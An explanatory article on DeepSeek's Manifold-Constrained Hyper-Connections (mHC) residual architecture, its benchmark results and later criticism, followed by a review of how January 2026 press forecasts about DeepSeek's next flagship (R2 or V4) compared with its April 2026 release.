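Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC) keep the streams but restrict how they mix. Every mixing matrix must be doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and each row and column adds up to 1. Each new stream is therefore a weighted average of the old ones, and because the columns also add up to 1, each old stream contributes a total weight of 1 and the average across the streams stays the same.

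To see the difference, suppose there are two streams, one holding the number 10 and the other holding 2. The table compares an unrestricted matrix, whose rows (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8) each add up to 1.1, with a doubly stochastic matrix, whose rows are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). The table leaves out what the layers add to the streams.

| Steps | Unrestricted: streams | Average | Doubly stochastic: streams | Average |
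|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 2 | 6 | 10 and 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 8.6 and 4.6 | 6.6 | 7.6 and 4.4 | 6 |
| 2 | 8.26 and 6.26 | 7.26 | 6.64 and 5.36 | 6 |
| 60 | about 1,827 each | 1,827 | 6 each | 6 |

Xie and colleagues rely on three properties of doubly stochastic matrices. Such a matrix can't increase the overall size of a signal (its spectral norm is at most 1). The product of two of them is also doubly stochastic, so a guarantee for one step holds for 60. Each one is also a weighted average of permutations, which are matrices that only reorder the streams. The example above gives 70% of the weight to leaving the streams in place and 30% to swapping them. The last property matters because it lets the streams exchange information, which they couldn't do if the model got perfect stability by never mixing them.

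They do have a drawback, also visible in the table. The average stays the same, but the gap between the two streams shrinks from 8 to 3.2 to 1.28, falling by 60% at each step. Xie and colleagues offered no theorems about this. In *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Li, Sha and Yang (2026) later proved more generally that the average of the streams behaves exactly like an ordinary residual network, while the differences between streams fade with depth unless the matrix only reorders the streams or keeps some groups of them apart. Layers keep writing new differences into the streams, so the extra width works as a memory of recent layers, and how far back it reaches depends on how strongly the matrices mix the streams.

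### Twenty rounds of Sinkhorn-Knopp

To satisfy the constraint, the model first computes an unrestricted *n*-by-*n* matrix from the streams, as in HC, and replaces each entry with its exponential to make it positive. It then applies the Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure, published in 1967, which divides each column by its sum and then each row by its sum. Dividing the rows slightly changes the column sums, so the procedure repeats, and each round brings the matrix closer to doubly stochastic.

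For example, a matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1) has rows of about (0.62, 0.38) and (0.29, 0.71) after one round, and its columns add up to 0.90 and 1.10. After two rounds, the columns add up to 0.99 and 1.01. With more rounds, the matrix approaches one with rows (⅔, ⅓) and (⅓, ⅔), in which every row and column adds up to exactly 1.

Only an infinite number of rounds is certain to make every row and column sum exact, and DeepSeek stops after 20. Each round ends by normalizing the rows, so the row sums are exact and any remaining error is in the columns. The gradient's gain depends on the column sums, so the gradient drifts slightly in mHC, while the forward signal doesn't blow up.

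The read-in and write-out weights have a simpler constraint. A sigmoid function keeps the read-in weights between 0 and 1, and a doubled sigmoid keeps the write-out weights between 0 and 2. HC allowed negative weights, and Xie and colleagues wanted to keep positive and negative weights from canceling each other's signals.

### The test models and their results

Xie and colleagues tested mHC by pre-training four mixture-of-experts models from scratch, with four streams in each case.

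| Model | Parameters used per token | Layers | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.61 billion | 12 | 39 billion |
| 9B | 1.66 billion | 18 | 105 billion |
| 27B | 4.14 billion | 30 | 262 billion |
| 3B, long run | 0.61 billion | 12 | 1.05 trillion |

DeepSeek trained the 27B model in three versions: a baseline with ordinary residual connections, one with HC, and one with mHC. Near step 12,000 of 50,000, the HC version's loss suddenly rose and its gradients became erratic. The mHC version had no such surge, and its gradients were about as steady as the baseline's. Its gain peaked at about 1.6, compared with 3,000 for HC. It finished with a loss 0.021 below the baseline's, or about 2% lower perplexity.

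The differences on benchmarks were larger. Scores are percentages, and the last row is a simple average of the eight.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Baseline | HC | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP | Reading with arithmetic | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
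| MATH | Competition mathematics | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA | Factual recall | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| Average | | 53.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

mHC beat the baseline on all eight tests, by 4.5 points on average. But HC had already gained 3.6 of those points, in spite of its loss surge, and it did slightly better than mHC on MATH. The scores come without error ranges, so the average gap of 0.9 points between HC and mHC could be partly luck. At this size, then, ByteDance's wider path accounts for most of the improvement, and DeepSeek's constraint mainly makes it safe to train.

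That matters more in bigger models, which usually have more layers and cost far more to restart when a run goes wrong. Xie and colleagues found that mHC's advantage over the baseline shrank only slightly between 3B and 27B, and they took the long 3B run as further evidence that the method scales. But the 27B model has only 4% of V3's parameters and trained on less than 2% as many tokens.

### Keeping the extra training time to 6.7%

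HC adds little arithmetic but a lot of data movement, and chips often spend more time fetching numbers than calculating with them. For each token and step, an ordinary residual connection reads two lists from memory and writes one. HC with four streams reads about 21 and writes about 13, roughly 11 times as much traffic, according to Xie and colleagues' formulas. It also stores more intermediate results for training and sends four times as much data between groups of chips that hold different parts of the model.

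To reduce this overhead, DeepSeek's engineers merged operations that use the same data into single programs on the chip, called fused kernels. One of these handles the mixing and the write-out together, which cuts the lists read at that stage from 13 to five and the lists written from 12 to four. All 20 Sinkhorn-Knopp rounds also run inside one kernel. To save memory, the software discards most of the streams' intermediate values after the forward pass and recalculates them when the gradient comes back, without repeating the compute-heavy attention and expert steps.

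The engineers also changed DualPipe, the schedule DeepSeek had described in the V3 report for training a model in stages across many chips. DualPipe has chips exchange data while they compute, so they spend less time waiting. With four streams, the chips had more data to exchange at each boundary between stages, so the engineers gave some of the mHC work its own high-priority queue and made long attention computations interruptible.

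With all this in place, mHC with four streams added 6.7% to training time. Xie and colleagues don't state the baseline, but the natural reading is an ordinary residual connection. Yang and Gao (2026), in *mHC-lite*, took it to be HC, in which case the increase over an ordinary residual connection would be larger.

### Criticism of the 20 rounds

Yang and Gao's paper, dated 12 January 2026, also criticized the method itself, arguing that 20 rounds don't reliably produce a doubly stochastic matrix. They trained small models with 45 million to 360 million parameters on about 1.3 billion tokens. Xie and colleagues had averaged each matrix over many tokens before examining it, which can hide extreme cases, so Yang and Gao examined each token's matrix separately.

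In about 28% of cases, the largest number entering the Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure was at least 10 trillion times the smallest, and 20 rounds may not be enough for a range that wide. Some column sums were off by as much as 100% in single matrices, and some were off by 220% in the product over a 24-layer model. Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, found similar errors in a 28-layer, 750-million-parameter model, where column sums reached 2.0 in single matrices and 3.6 in the product.

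Those are the worst cases. In *KromHC*, Zhou, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured an average error of about 0.05 over 24 steps in a 12-layer model, so most columns are nearly right, with large errors in only a few.

Li and colleagues explain that the procedure is least accurate for matrices that keep the streams most distinct. Near the solution, if a matrix shrinks the differences between streams to some fraction of their size, each round shrinks the remaining error to the square of that fraction. The matrix that the earlier example was approaching shrinks differences to a third, so the error falls to about a ninth per round, and 20 rounds are more than enough. With a matrix that preserves 98% of the differences, each round removes only about 4% of the error, and nearly half would be left after 20. Li and colleagues attribute the gain of 1.6 in DeepSeek's 27B model to stopping early.

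Several papers offer exact replacements. Yang and Gao's mHC-lite uses the fact that every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutations. Four streams have 24 permutations, so the model learns 24 weights that add up to 1, but eight streams would require 40,320. Zhou and colleagues avoid this growth by building the large matrix out of 2-by-2 ones. With four streams, their method needs about half as many extra parameters as mHC. *TBP-mHC* (2026) and *oHC* (2026) repeat the objection to a finite number of rounds, and *oHC* replaces the doubly stochastic matrices with rotations.

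The exact methods don't clearly beat mHC, which suggests that its approximation does no serious damage. Across six comparisons of validation loss (the loss on text held back from training), mHC-lite did better than mHC in three, worse in two and the same in one. In Zhou and colleagues' larger model, with 186 million parameters, the loss was 2.966 for KromHC, 2.964 for mHC and 2.972 for mHC-lite. On CORE, a combined score over 22 tasks, KromHC led with 16.9 and mHC scored 16.0. But mHC-lite, which is just as exact as KromHC, scored 13.2, below the 14.8 of ordinary residual connections, so it's hard to credit exactness for KromHC's lead.

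An image-recognition experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks with linear constraints*, Yang, Gu and Yuan (2026) computed the projection exactly in a model with eight streams and got a slightly lower loss than with 20 rounds of Sinkhorn-Knopp. Their method also used 11% less memory at its peak, 64,190 megabytes against 72,246. DeepSeek might not see that saving, because its kernel recalculates the results of every round, while the version of Sinkhorn-Knopp they tested stores them.

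The column errors are real, but none of these papers reports an mHC training run that failed because of them. Yang and Gao's results support DeepSeek's main claim. In their smallest model, HC and mHC improved on ordinary residual connections by about the same amount. In their 24-layer model, HC did slightly worse than ordinary residual connections, while mHC still did clearly better.

### Criticism of the constraint

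Another objection is that doubly stochastic matrices are too restrictive, even when computed exactly. Liu, Zhang and Li found that the mixing matrices in their trained models stayed very close to the identity matrix, which does not mix the streams. The typical largest entry in a row was between 0.90 and 1. They argue that any mixing under this constraint reduces the differences between streams, so the model learns to mix as little as possible. They propose a looser constraint that allows negative entries but still prevents amplification.

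They tested it on three models with 0.75 billion to 1.5 billion parameters. Averaged over eight benchmarks, mHC scored 0, 0.5 and 0.5 points higher than ordinary residual connections, and the looser version scored 1.0, 0.8 and 1.2 points higher than mHC. mHC's gain of at most half a point is much smaller than the 4.5 points it gained in DeepSeek's 27B model. The comparison is rough, because the benchmarks mostly differ and models this small can't do some of them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, all the models scored about 25%, the same as guessing.

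The result hardest to reconcile with DeepSeek's account is in *cmHC*, a November 2026 paper from China Telecom, Huawei and two universities. It includes a control that Xie and colleagues did not report, in which four streams never mix. The table gives validation loss on one of the paper's two datasets, averaged over three runs.

| Connection | 45 million parameters | 120 million | 360 million |
|---|---|---|---|
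| One stream (ordinary residual) | 3.564 | 3.336 | 3.244 |
| Four streams, no mixing | 3.474 | 3.259 | 3.191 |
| HC | 3.480 | 3.268 | 3.236 |
| mHC | 3.478 | 3.256 | 3.192 |
| cmHC | 3.469 | 3.254 | 3.190 |

Going from one stream to four helps a lot, and mHC's mixing adds almost nothing beyond that. Xie and colleagues concluded that mixing supplied most of the gain, but each of their tests either included learned mixing or fixed all the weights. They never tested learned read-in and write-out weights with streams that don't mix, which could have captured most of the same benefit.

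This may not carry over to larger models, though. Li and colleagues point out that many entries in DeepSeek's published examples of trained 27B matrices lie between 0.05 and 0.5, so those streams were mixing a good deal. The starting values could explain part of the contrast. Yang and Gao began training with matrices almost equal to the identity, and later papers did the same. In a *cmHC* test that began training near a different permutation, the matrices stayed near that one instead. In short runs on small models, the matrices may not have had time to move far.

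The cmHC method forces a little mixing only in the first few layers. Its developers also tried it on mixture-of-experts models with 6 billion and 300 billion parameters, the latter more than ten times the size of DeepSeek's largest published test. At 6 billion, cmHC finished with a loss only 0.002 below mHC's. At 300 billion, its loss was 0.0157 lower and its gradients were steadier, but that was after just 2,000 steps, when a small early lead can still disappear. By late 2026, researchers had found several ways to match mHC and perhaps improve on it slightly, and had questioned the explanation for why it works, but they had not shown that a company would be wrong to train a large model with mHC.

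### Hints of a future model

None of these follow-up papers was available on 31 December. Outsiders who wanted to know about DeepSeek's next model had only the mHC paper, which contained a few useful details.

The paper's most direct hints about DeepSeek's next flagship model are its references to training that it doesn't otherwise describe. Xie and colleagues write in the introduction that "in-house large-scale training" shows that mHC works at scale, and they give the 6.7% figure in the same statement. After the scaling results, they add that in-house large-scale experiments support the same conclusion. They give no model size, number of tokens or results for these runs. In the second mention, they present the in-house experiments as additional to the published ones, which suggests that DeepSeek had already tried mHC on something bigger than the 27B model, though the phrase could just mean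 that model.

DeepSeek's engineering work also suggests that it planned to train larger models. It wrote custom kernels and altered the schedule it had used for V3. This work helps mainly in very large training runs. If DeepSeek had only wanted to publish an idea, it could have trained its test models slowly and left the optimization to others. At 27 billion parameters, HC recovered from its loss surge and still beat the baseline comfortably, so DeepSeek had little need for a more stable version unless it planned to go beyond that size.

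The test models also follow the company's working design, with V2's attention mechanism, the small and shared experts of DeepSeekMoE, and the bias method for load balancing. The paper's 20 authors include the researchers who led three earlier architecture papers, on DeepSeekMoE, load balancing and Native Sparse Attention. Liang is also an author, though his name on a paper had not been a useful sign before.

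A forecaster relying only on the record of earlier papers might have put the chance that the next flagship would use mHC between 36% and 57%. The in-house runs and the work on DualPipe justify a higher estimate, probably well above 50%.

The paper does not mention R2 or V4, or give a release date. Xie and colleagues trained every test model from scratch and do not discuss post-training, so if anything the method pointed to a new V model rather than a successor to R1. The paper also did not preview a complete architecture, since its test models handled only 4,096 tokens at a time and did not include V3.2's sparse attention. The closing paragraph's mention of "next-generation foundational architectures" expresses a hope for the whole field, which is a common way to end a research paper, although the wording resembles what DeepSeek said about V3.2-Exp.

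## What reporters and analysts predicted in January 2026

The mHC paper gave no product name or release date. In the first week of January 2026, most reporters and analysts who wrote about it expected a model called R2 in February, based mostly on the paper and a year-old expectation of R2. On 9 January The Information, citing people with direct knowledge of DeepSeek's plans, reported that a model called V4 was coming at about the same time. The press used both names for the rest of the month.

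### Bloomberg's story and the analysts' comment

Bloomberg covered the paper in the week it appeared, in a story that The Star reprinted as *DeepSeek touts new training method as China pushes AI efficiency*. The reporters wrote that such publications "have foreshadowed the release of major models in the past". They recalled the success of R1 and said anticipation was growing for the next flagship, "widely dubbed the R2, expected around the Spring Festival in February". The Spring Festival, or Lunar New Year, fell on 17 February in 2026.

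Reporters who wrote that DeepSeek's papers had foreshadowed its models didn't say which papers or which models, or who expected R2 in February. "Foreshadowed" could mean that a paper reveals what the next model will contain or when it will arrive. DeepSeek's earlier papers had been a fairly good guide to the content of its models but almost no guide to their release dates. Because the word appeared just before a February forecast, readers would naturally think it referred to the date.

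In the same story, Robert Lea and Jasmine Lyu of Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, wrote that R2 "could launch in the next few months" and "has potential to upend the global AI sector again", despite Google's recent gains. They cited LiveBench, a ranking of language models, where Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI in November to take a top-three place and low-cost Chinese models held two of the top 15 places.

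Lea and Lyu don't mention mHC, and their comment doesn't depend on it, so the reporters themselves made the connection between the paper and the next model. Lea and Lyu also gave a looser timeframe than the reporters, since "the next few months" extends well past February. The rankings show that cheap Chinese models could compete near the top, which is some reason to take a new DeepSeek model seriously. But two places out of 15 is a modest share, and the rankings don't show how good R2 was or whether it was ready.

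### Liang's name on the paper

Another argument, from the South China Morning Post, was that Liang, the paper's last author, had uploaded it to arXiv himself, as he had done with the papers on V3 and R1. Other researchers usually uploaded studies with no direct link to products. This account of the newspaper's report comes from MEXC's *DeepSeek Introduces mHC Architecture to Improve Large Model Training*, a repost of a retelling. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *DeepSeek Signals Next AI Model Direction With New Training Research* also pointed to the upload, and reported speculation about a major update "in the coming weeks".

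Liang's upload of the paper is better evidence than his authorship, which had not been a useful sign before. If he uploads only the work he considers most important, the upload makes it somewhat more likely that DeepSeek meant to use mHC.

The mHC paper doesn't help predict the new model's release date. The V3 and R1 papers reached arXiv just after the models they described. If the mHC paper had followed that pattern, the new model would already have been out.

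The newspaper also quoted Florian Brand, a doctoral researcher at Trier University. In MEXC's paraphrase, Brand said that DeepSeek's papers often indicate which models are coming next, and that R1 had followed the same pattern, with the paper first and then the launch. The R1 report doesn't fit that pattern, because it came after the model. DeepSeekMath, which introduced R1's training algorithm, fits better, but it appeared 11 months before R1, too early to help anyone predict a launch within weeks. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East made the narrower claim that the papers had often foreshadowed "architectural choices" in later models. The record supports this claim much better.

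As another reason to expect a model soon, the magazine noted that DeepSeek had released R1 just before a national holiday the previous year. R1 came out nine days before the 2025 Lunar New Year, but V2 had come out in May 2024 and V3 on 26 December 2024, so only one of the three flagship releases fit the pattern.

### Two analysts who disagreed about R2

Business Insider asked two market analysts about the paper at the start of January. One of them, Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, said DeepSeek would definitely use the method in its new model, given the company's track record. Su also expected rival laboratories to develop their own versions.

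Wei Sun, who covers AI for Counterpoint Research, called mHC a striking breakthrough, a phrase that other outlets repeated. Sun thought DeepSeek would probably not release a separate R2. DeepSeek had already added its improvements to R1 to the V3 line, so Sun thought mHC could become the basis of V4 instead.

Sun made this forecast several days before The Information reported the name V4. The forecast required no inside knowledge, because V3.1 had publicly replaced R1 in August 2025. Su's "definitely" was stronger than the evidence supported, though a probability well above 50% was reasonable.

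### The R2 forecast in other outlets

Other outlets dropped some of the hedges when they repeated the R2 forecast. On 4 January, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Unveils New AI Development Method in Research Paper* (2026) described the paper in almost the same words as Bloomberg, but claimed that DeepSeek itself had said R2 would launch around the Lunar New Year. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and MEXC both note that the company had not announced a date. The most likely explanation is that someone at TMTPost condensed Bloomberg's story and mistook the reporters' expectation for the company's.

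Reports also began to link mHC to R2 more firmly. On 5 January, Scollon (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek boasts another AI "breakthrough"*, in the newsletter The Peak, that DeepSeek had likely used the method to train R2, and asked whether another "DeepSeek moment" was brewing. A day later, *DeepSeek introduces Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for R2* (Gülen, 2026) presented the connection as a fact in its headline, although the article says only that mHC could serve as R2's framework. Nobody had produced new evidence about R2 in those six days.

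Techzine's *DeepSeek breakthrough gives LLMs the highways it has long needed* was more careful. It said R2 "could suddenly emerge as the frontrunner", depending on the model's scale and on whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had already secretly developed something similar. It expected market volatility like that after R1, and said the true value of mHC remained to be seen.

### Where the V4 reports came from

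The reports that V4 would launch in February all go back to one story, which The Information published on 9 January. It said DeepSeek expected to launch V4, the successor to V3, "in the coming weeks", citing two people with direct knowledge of the plan. It also said the model had strong coding abilities.

Reuters relayed The Information's story the same day in *DeepSeek to launch new AI model focused on coding in February*, but said it could not immediately verify the report (Sharma, 2026). On 10 January, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) added that the launch was due in mid-February. It also reported that DeepSeek's employees had found in internal tests that V4 could beat Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models at coding, and that the model had made a breakthrough in handling very long coding prompts.

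A fuller retelling on DevOps.com, *DeepSeek to Unfurl AI Model With Enhanced Coding Capabilities in February*, includes the sources' warning, missing from shorter versions, that the date could still shift. It also says V4 had become better at picking up patterns throughout its training "without degradation". That might be a garbled description of more stable training, which is what mHC is for, but it is too vague to show that V4 used the method.

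A reader who saw the February date in four or five places in January was therefore still relying on two anonymous sources. Those sources knew DeepSeek's plan, so they were better placed than anyone guessing from a research paper. But DeepSeek could still miss its planned date, as it had with R2, which it had planned to release in May 2025.

The best independent evidence came from DeepSeek's own code. On 21 January, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly prepares new flagship AI model ahead of Lunar New Year* (2026) reported that developers had found references to an unknown "MODEL1" in FlashMLA, a library DeepSeek publishes on GitHub. The code listed MODEL1 next to "V32", its label for V3.2. The two differed in how they stored information about earlier tokens, how they handled sparse attention, and their support for 8-bit numbers when generating text. The developers concluded that MODEL1 had a separate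 architecture.

This code is better evidence than a method paper that a new model is coming, because a company has little reason to write it for a model it doesn't intend to run. But it doesn't show when the model will be released or whether it uses mHC. FlashMLA handles attention, while mHC changes the residual connections between layers, so the FlashMLA code could look much the same with or without mHC. TechNode reported that some developers speculated the new model would include both mHC and Engram, a lookup memory that DeepSeek had described in another paper that month.

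### The doubters, and DeepSeek's silence

In mid-January the South China Morning Post published a more skeptical report, which The Star ran as *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release*. It quoted Zhang Ruiwang, an information systems architect in Beijing, who said a V4 or R2 release around the Lunar New Year was not expected to stun the world as DeepSeek had the year before. Zhang thought it mattered more that a Chinese company was making AI available to everyone, and he saw the papers as an attempt to prove that better infrastructure could make models more efficient and more capable.

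Zhang gave no detailed argument against a second shock, but a good one is that investors had known for a year that a small Chinese company could do so well so cheaply. Surprise at this caused part of the reaction to R1, so a second DeepSeek model would have to be much better or much cheaper than investors expected to have the same effect.

The newspaper also reported talk of delays to "V4 and R2", as if they were two separate models, a week after The Information had named only V4. DeepSeek declined to comment on reports that V4 would be released at the Lunar New Year. Its refusal is almost no evidence either way, since the company rarely commented on its plans.

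The mHC paper was one of three that DeepSeek released within two weeks, and any of them could have been read as a sign of a February launch. An updated version of the R1 paper came out in early January, and the Engram paper followed on the 13th. The newspaper noted that all 18 core R1 scientists appeared to have stayed with the company, which suggested it could still build a flagship model.

### In what sense mHC is efficient

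Much of the coverage presented mHC as a way to use less computing power. Bloomberg, citing the paper's authors, reported that it was meant to improve scalability while reducing the "computational and energy demands" of training. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East said the method reduced memory and compute demands while preserving performance. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek kicks off 2026 with paper signalling push to train bigger models* (2026), a brief on the South China Morning Post's first report, described mHC as part of a push to make models more cost-effective. Constellation Research's *DeepSeek's paper latest evidence AI muscle head era coming to end* (2026) took it as one more sign that AI would need less compute.

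Xie and colleagues, however, reported that mHC added 6.7% to training time and that the resulting model did better on all eight benchmarks. They call the extra computation negligible, a description Constellation Research quotes, but it is still an increase. In their conclusion, they use "energy" to mean the strength of the signals passing through the network, not electricity.

Some outlets described the method accurately. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek develops mHC AI architecture to boost model performance* (2026) presented it on 1 January as an improvement in performance with a small hardware overhead, though it gave the figure as 6.27%. Scollon, who admitted to not grasping the technical details, came closer to the paper than most of the longer articles did, writing that mHC let developers build better systems "without spending much more money".

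Still, it is fair to call mHC efficient if that means getting a better model from the same amount of chip time. An mHC version of the 27-billion-parameter test model would train on about 246 billion tokens (262 ÷ 1.067) in the time the ordinary version took to train on 262 billion. Losing the last 6% of a training run usually lowers a model's quality very little, probably by less than mHC raised it, so the mHC version should still be better. DeepSeek could also save computation by stopping training once the mHC version matched the ordinary model, but Xie and colleagues don't report how much this would save.

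The word is also fair in a comparison with ByteDance's unrestricted Hyper-Connections, which carry a greater risk of losing an expensive run to instability.

The DevOps.com article went further and said the new architecture could let DeepSeek build larger models without a proportional increase in chips. The claim has some basis, because mHC widens the residual path without increasing the compute used by the layers themselves. But most of a large model's parameters are in its experts, and mHC doesn't reduce the compute needed to train them. A model with more layers or bigger experts would still need proportionally more chips.

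If mHC had cut the cost of training sharply, that would have been a reason to expect another fall in Nvidia's shares like the one in January 2025. But mHC makes training slightly slower and the model somewhat better, which gives investors much less reason to worry about demand for chips.

### Four claims and how to test them

The January forecasts covered the next flagship's name, release date, use of mHC and effect on the industry. A forecaster could be right about one of these and wrong about the others. A dash in the table means the forecaster made no clear prediction on that point.

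| Forecaster | January 2026 | Name | Release | Use of mHC | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's reporters | First days | R2 | Around the Spring Festival | Implied | – |
| Lea and Lyu | First days | R2 | "Next few months" | – | "Potential to upend" the sector |
| Su | First days | – | – | Definite | Rivals adapt the method |
| Sun | First days | V4, probably no R2 | – | Possible | – |
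| Scollon | 5th | R2 | – | Likely | Possible second shock |
| The Information's sources | 9th | V4 | Coming weeks | – | – |
| Zhang | Middle | V4 or R2 | – | – | No second shock |
| Developers cited by TechNode | 21st | – | – | Possible | – |
| Techzine | Undated | R2 | – | Implied | Likely market volatility |

A forecast of R2 is right only if DeepSeek itself gives its next flagship that name, and the same rule applies to V4. Counting any new DeepSeek model that reasons better than R1 would be too loose, because V3.2 had already met that standard in December 2025, before anyone made these forecasts.

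The release date is the first day outsiders can use or download the model, even if DeepSeek calls it a preview. The Spring Festival forecasts are right if that day fell in February 2026. Lea and Lyu's "next few months" has no clear end, but it might mean by the end of March or, more generously, by the end of April. Based on DeepSeek's earlier release dates alone, the chance of a flagship in any four-month period was about 45%, so Lea and Lyu would deserve little credit for being right under the April deadline.

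The forecast that the flagship would use mHC can only be checked against DeepSeek's technical report or published code. It is right if the model has several residual streams and keeps their mixing matrices doubly stochastic, or nearly so, as in the paper. It is partly right if DeepSeek kept the streams but used a different constraint, and wrong if the model went back to ordinary residual connections. The paper was direct evidence for this claim but not for the other three.

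Lea and Lyu wrote that R2 had the potential to upend the sector. That claim can't be proved wrong as worded, because a model can have potential and still change nothing. A testable version is that the release would cause a shock comparable to January 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. A reasonable threshold is that Nvidia's shares fall at least 10% within a week of the release and financial reporters at the time name DeepSeek as a main cause. A smaller move would be enough to confirm Techzine's forecast of volatility. Zhang's forecast applied to a release around the Lunar New Year, so a later launch would test it only indirectly. Su's prediction about rivals doesn't depend on the flagship. Researchers elsewhere were publishing their own versions of mHC by 12 January, but the harder test is whether other companies used one in a model they released.

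## The missed February date and the reception of V4, February to August 2026

DeepSeek had not released a new flagship by the Spring Festival on 17 February 2026. It released a preview of V4, but not R2, on 24 April, 66 days after the holiday and 114 days after the mHC paper. Nvidia's shares closed at a record high that day. The January forecasters who named February, R2 or a second market shock were wrong, and only Lea and Lyu's forecast of the "next few months" is open to much debate.

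### The Spring Festival and the February test

Some reporters had warned of a delay before the holiday. According to Newsquawk's *DeepSeek is expected to only release a minor upgrade to V3*, the South China Morning Post's sources expected only a minor V3 upgrade by the holiday because DeepSeek needed more time to train its next flagship, a model with a trillion parameters. V4-Pro turned out to have 1.6 trillion parameters, so these sources probably knew something about it.

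On 11 February DeepSeek began testing a new model on its website and app. AAStocks' *DeepSeek Testing New Long-Text Model Structure With Unchanged API Service* reported that an official assistant had told a group of developers that the model could handle a million tokens of text at once. Developers who paid to use DeepSeek's models in their own software still got V3.2, which was limited to 128,000 tokens. LongPort's *Is the new model from DeepSeek here?* (2026) found that the test model's knowledge ran to May 2025. When the article's author asked the chatbot what it was, it said it was probably not V4 but either the final version of V3 or a last test before V4. Chatbots are often wrong about their own identity, so that answer is weak evidence.

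The February test put an unnamed model inside an app, which is not the flagship launch that anyone had predicted. DeepSeek didn't announce the model as V4, and its list of releases has nothing between V3.2 on 1 December and V4 on 24 April. The model may have been an early V4, since V4 also accepts a million tokens. If so, some of the public could use it six days before the holiday, and on a generous reading the February forecasts were right.

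The test version was a better clue to V4's timing than the mHC paper. DeepSeek usually releases the full model two months after a test version, so anyone relying on that pattern would have guessed mid-April, about ten days too early.

Meanwhile, DeepSeek's Chinese rivals were releasing models. Zhipu AI released GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters, on 11 February, and its Hong Kong shares rose 34%, according to the newsletter AI Central. ByteDance updated its Doubao model, and MiniMax released two models that it advertised as nearly as good as the best, at a twentieth of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The delay meant V4 would face stronger domestic competition than R1 had.

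### The later dates

In late February, sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers several weeks to prepare their software for the new model, but had not given Nvidia or AMD access to it (The Standard, *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say*). Chipmakers can do little of this work without a version of the model to run, so V4 was probably well advanced by then.

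The Financial Times then reported that V4 would come out in the first week of March and would generate pictures and video as well as text. TechNode's *DeepSeek plans V4 multimodal model release this week, sources say* (2026) and The Independent's *DeepSeek to release long-awaited AI model to challenge ChatGPT* (2026) repeated this. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 tests China’s AI ambitions against US rivals* added that the launch would come before China's annual parliamentary meetings, which began on 4 March. V4 did not come out that week, and around 9 April an AFP feature in The Standard, *Waiting for DeepSeek new model to test China's AI ambitions* (2026), described it as "nowhere in sight". When V4 was released, it handled only text.

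The Information had already published a more accurate report on 3 April, saying V4 would likely be released in the next few weeks. A week later, CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026) reported that Liang had told staff to expect it in late April.

| Report | Outlet | Date given for V4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | The Information | Coming weeks, or mid-February in fuller retellings | About ten weeks late |
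| Start of March | Financial Times | First week of March | About seven weeks late |
| 3 April | The Information | Next few weeks | Right, after three weeks |
| 10 April | CnTechPost | Late April | Right, after two weeks |

All four reports had the right name, which suggests that their sources had inside information. The early dates were probably real plans that slipped. Three months before a launch, a source can't know whether the training will go well, but two weeks before, the product is nearly finished. Anyone who keeps predicting a launch "within weeks" will also be right eventually, so CnTechPost's narrower date deserves more credit than The Information's in April.

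The South China Morning Post's sources blamed training for the delay. Preparing V4 for Chinese chips may have added to it. *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (Reuters, 2026), relaying The Information's April story, reported that DeepSeek had spent several months rewriting parts of the model's code with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer.

### V4 and the missing R2

DeepSeek released the preview in two sizes. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and V4-Flash uses 13 billion of 284 billion. DeepSeek's model card (2026) lists three settings for both models: Non-think for quick answers without reasoning, Think High for ordinary reasoning, and Think Max for very long reasoning.

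The model name "deepseek-reasoner", which had once referred to R1, now pointed to V4-Flash in thinking mode. DeepSeek announced that it would retire the name on 24 July 2026. Its developer service would then no longer have a separate name for a reasoning model, although many people had expected a new reasoning model around that time.

In the first days of January, Sun had correctly predicted the name V4 without inside sources, and had said there would probably be no separate R2. The Information's sources also had the name right. Bloomberg's reporters, Lea and Lyu, Scollon and Techzine had all written of R2, which was the wrong name.

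Lea and Lyu may also have been wrong about the date, depending on what they meant by R2. If they meant a separate successor to R1, their forecast failed, because no such model had come out by November. But Bloomberg's story presented R2 as a popular name for the next flagship. In that case they meant V4, which came out in the fourth month after their comment. That was 24 days too late for a deadline at the end of March, but six days early for one at the end of April.

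The looser reading of the name seems fairer, because Lea and Lyu were writing about DeepSeek's next big model and couldn't know what the company would call it. They still deserve little credit for the date, because any four-month period had a nearly even chance of including a flagship release. Bloomberg's reporters had pointed to February, which was wrong whichever model they meant.

A forecaster who applied the four-month median lag of DeepSeek's successful method papers to the mHC paper would have predicted a V4 release at the end of April. The forecast would have looked impressive, but its accuracy would have been mostly luck, because the median was based on only three earlier cases.

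### Share prices after the release

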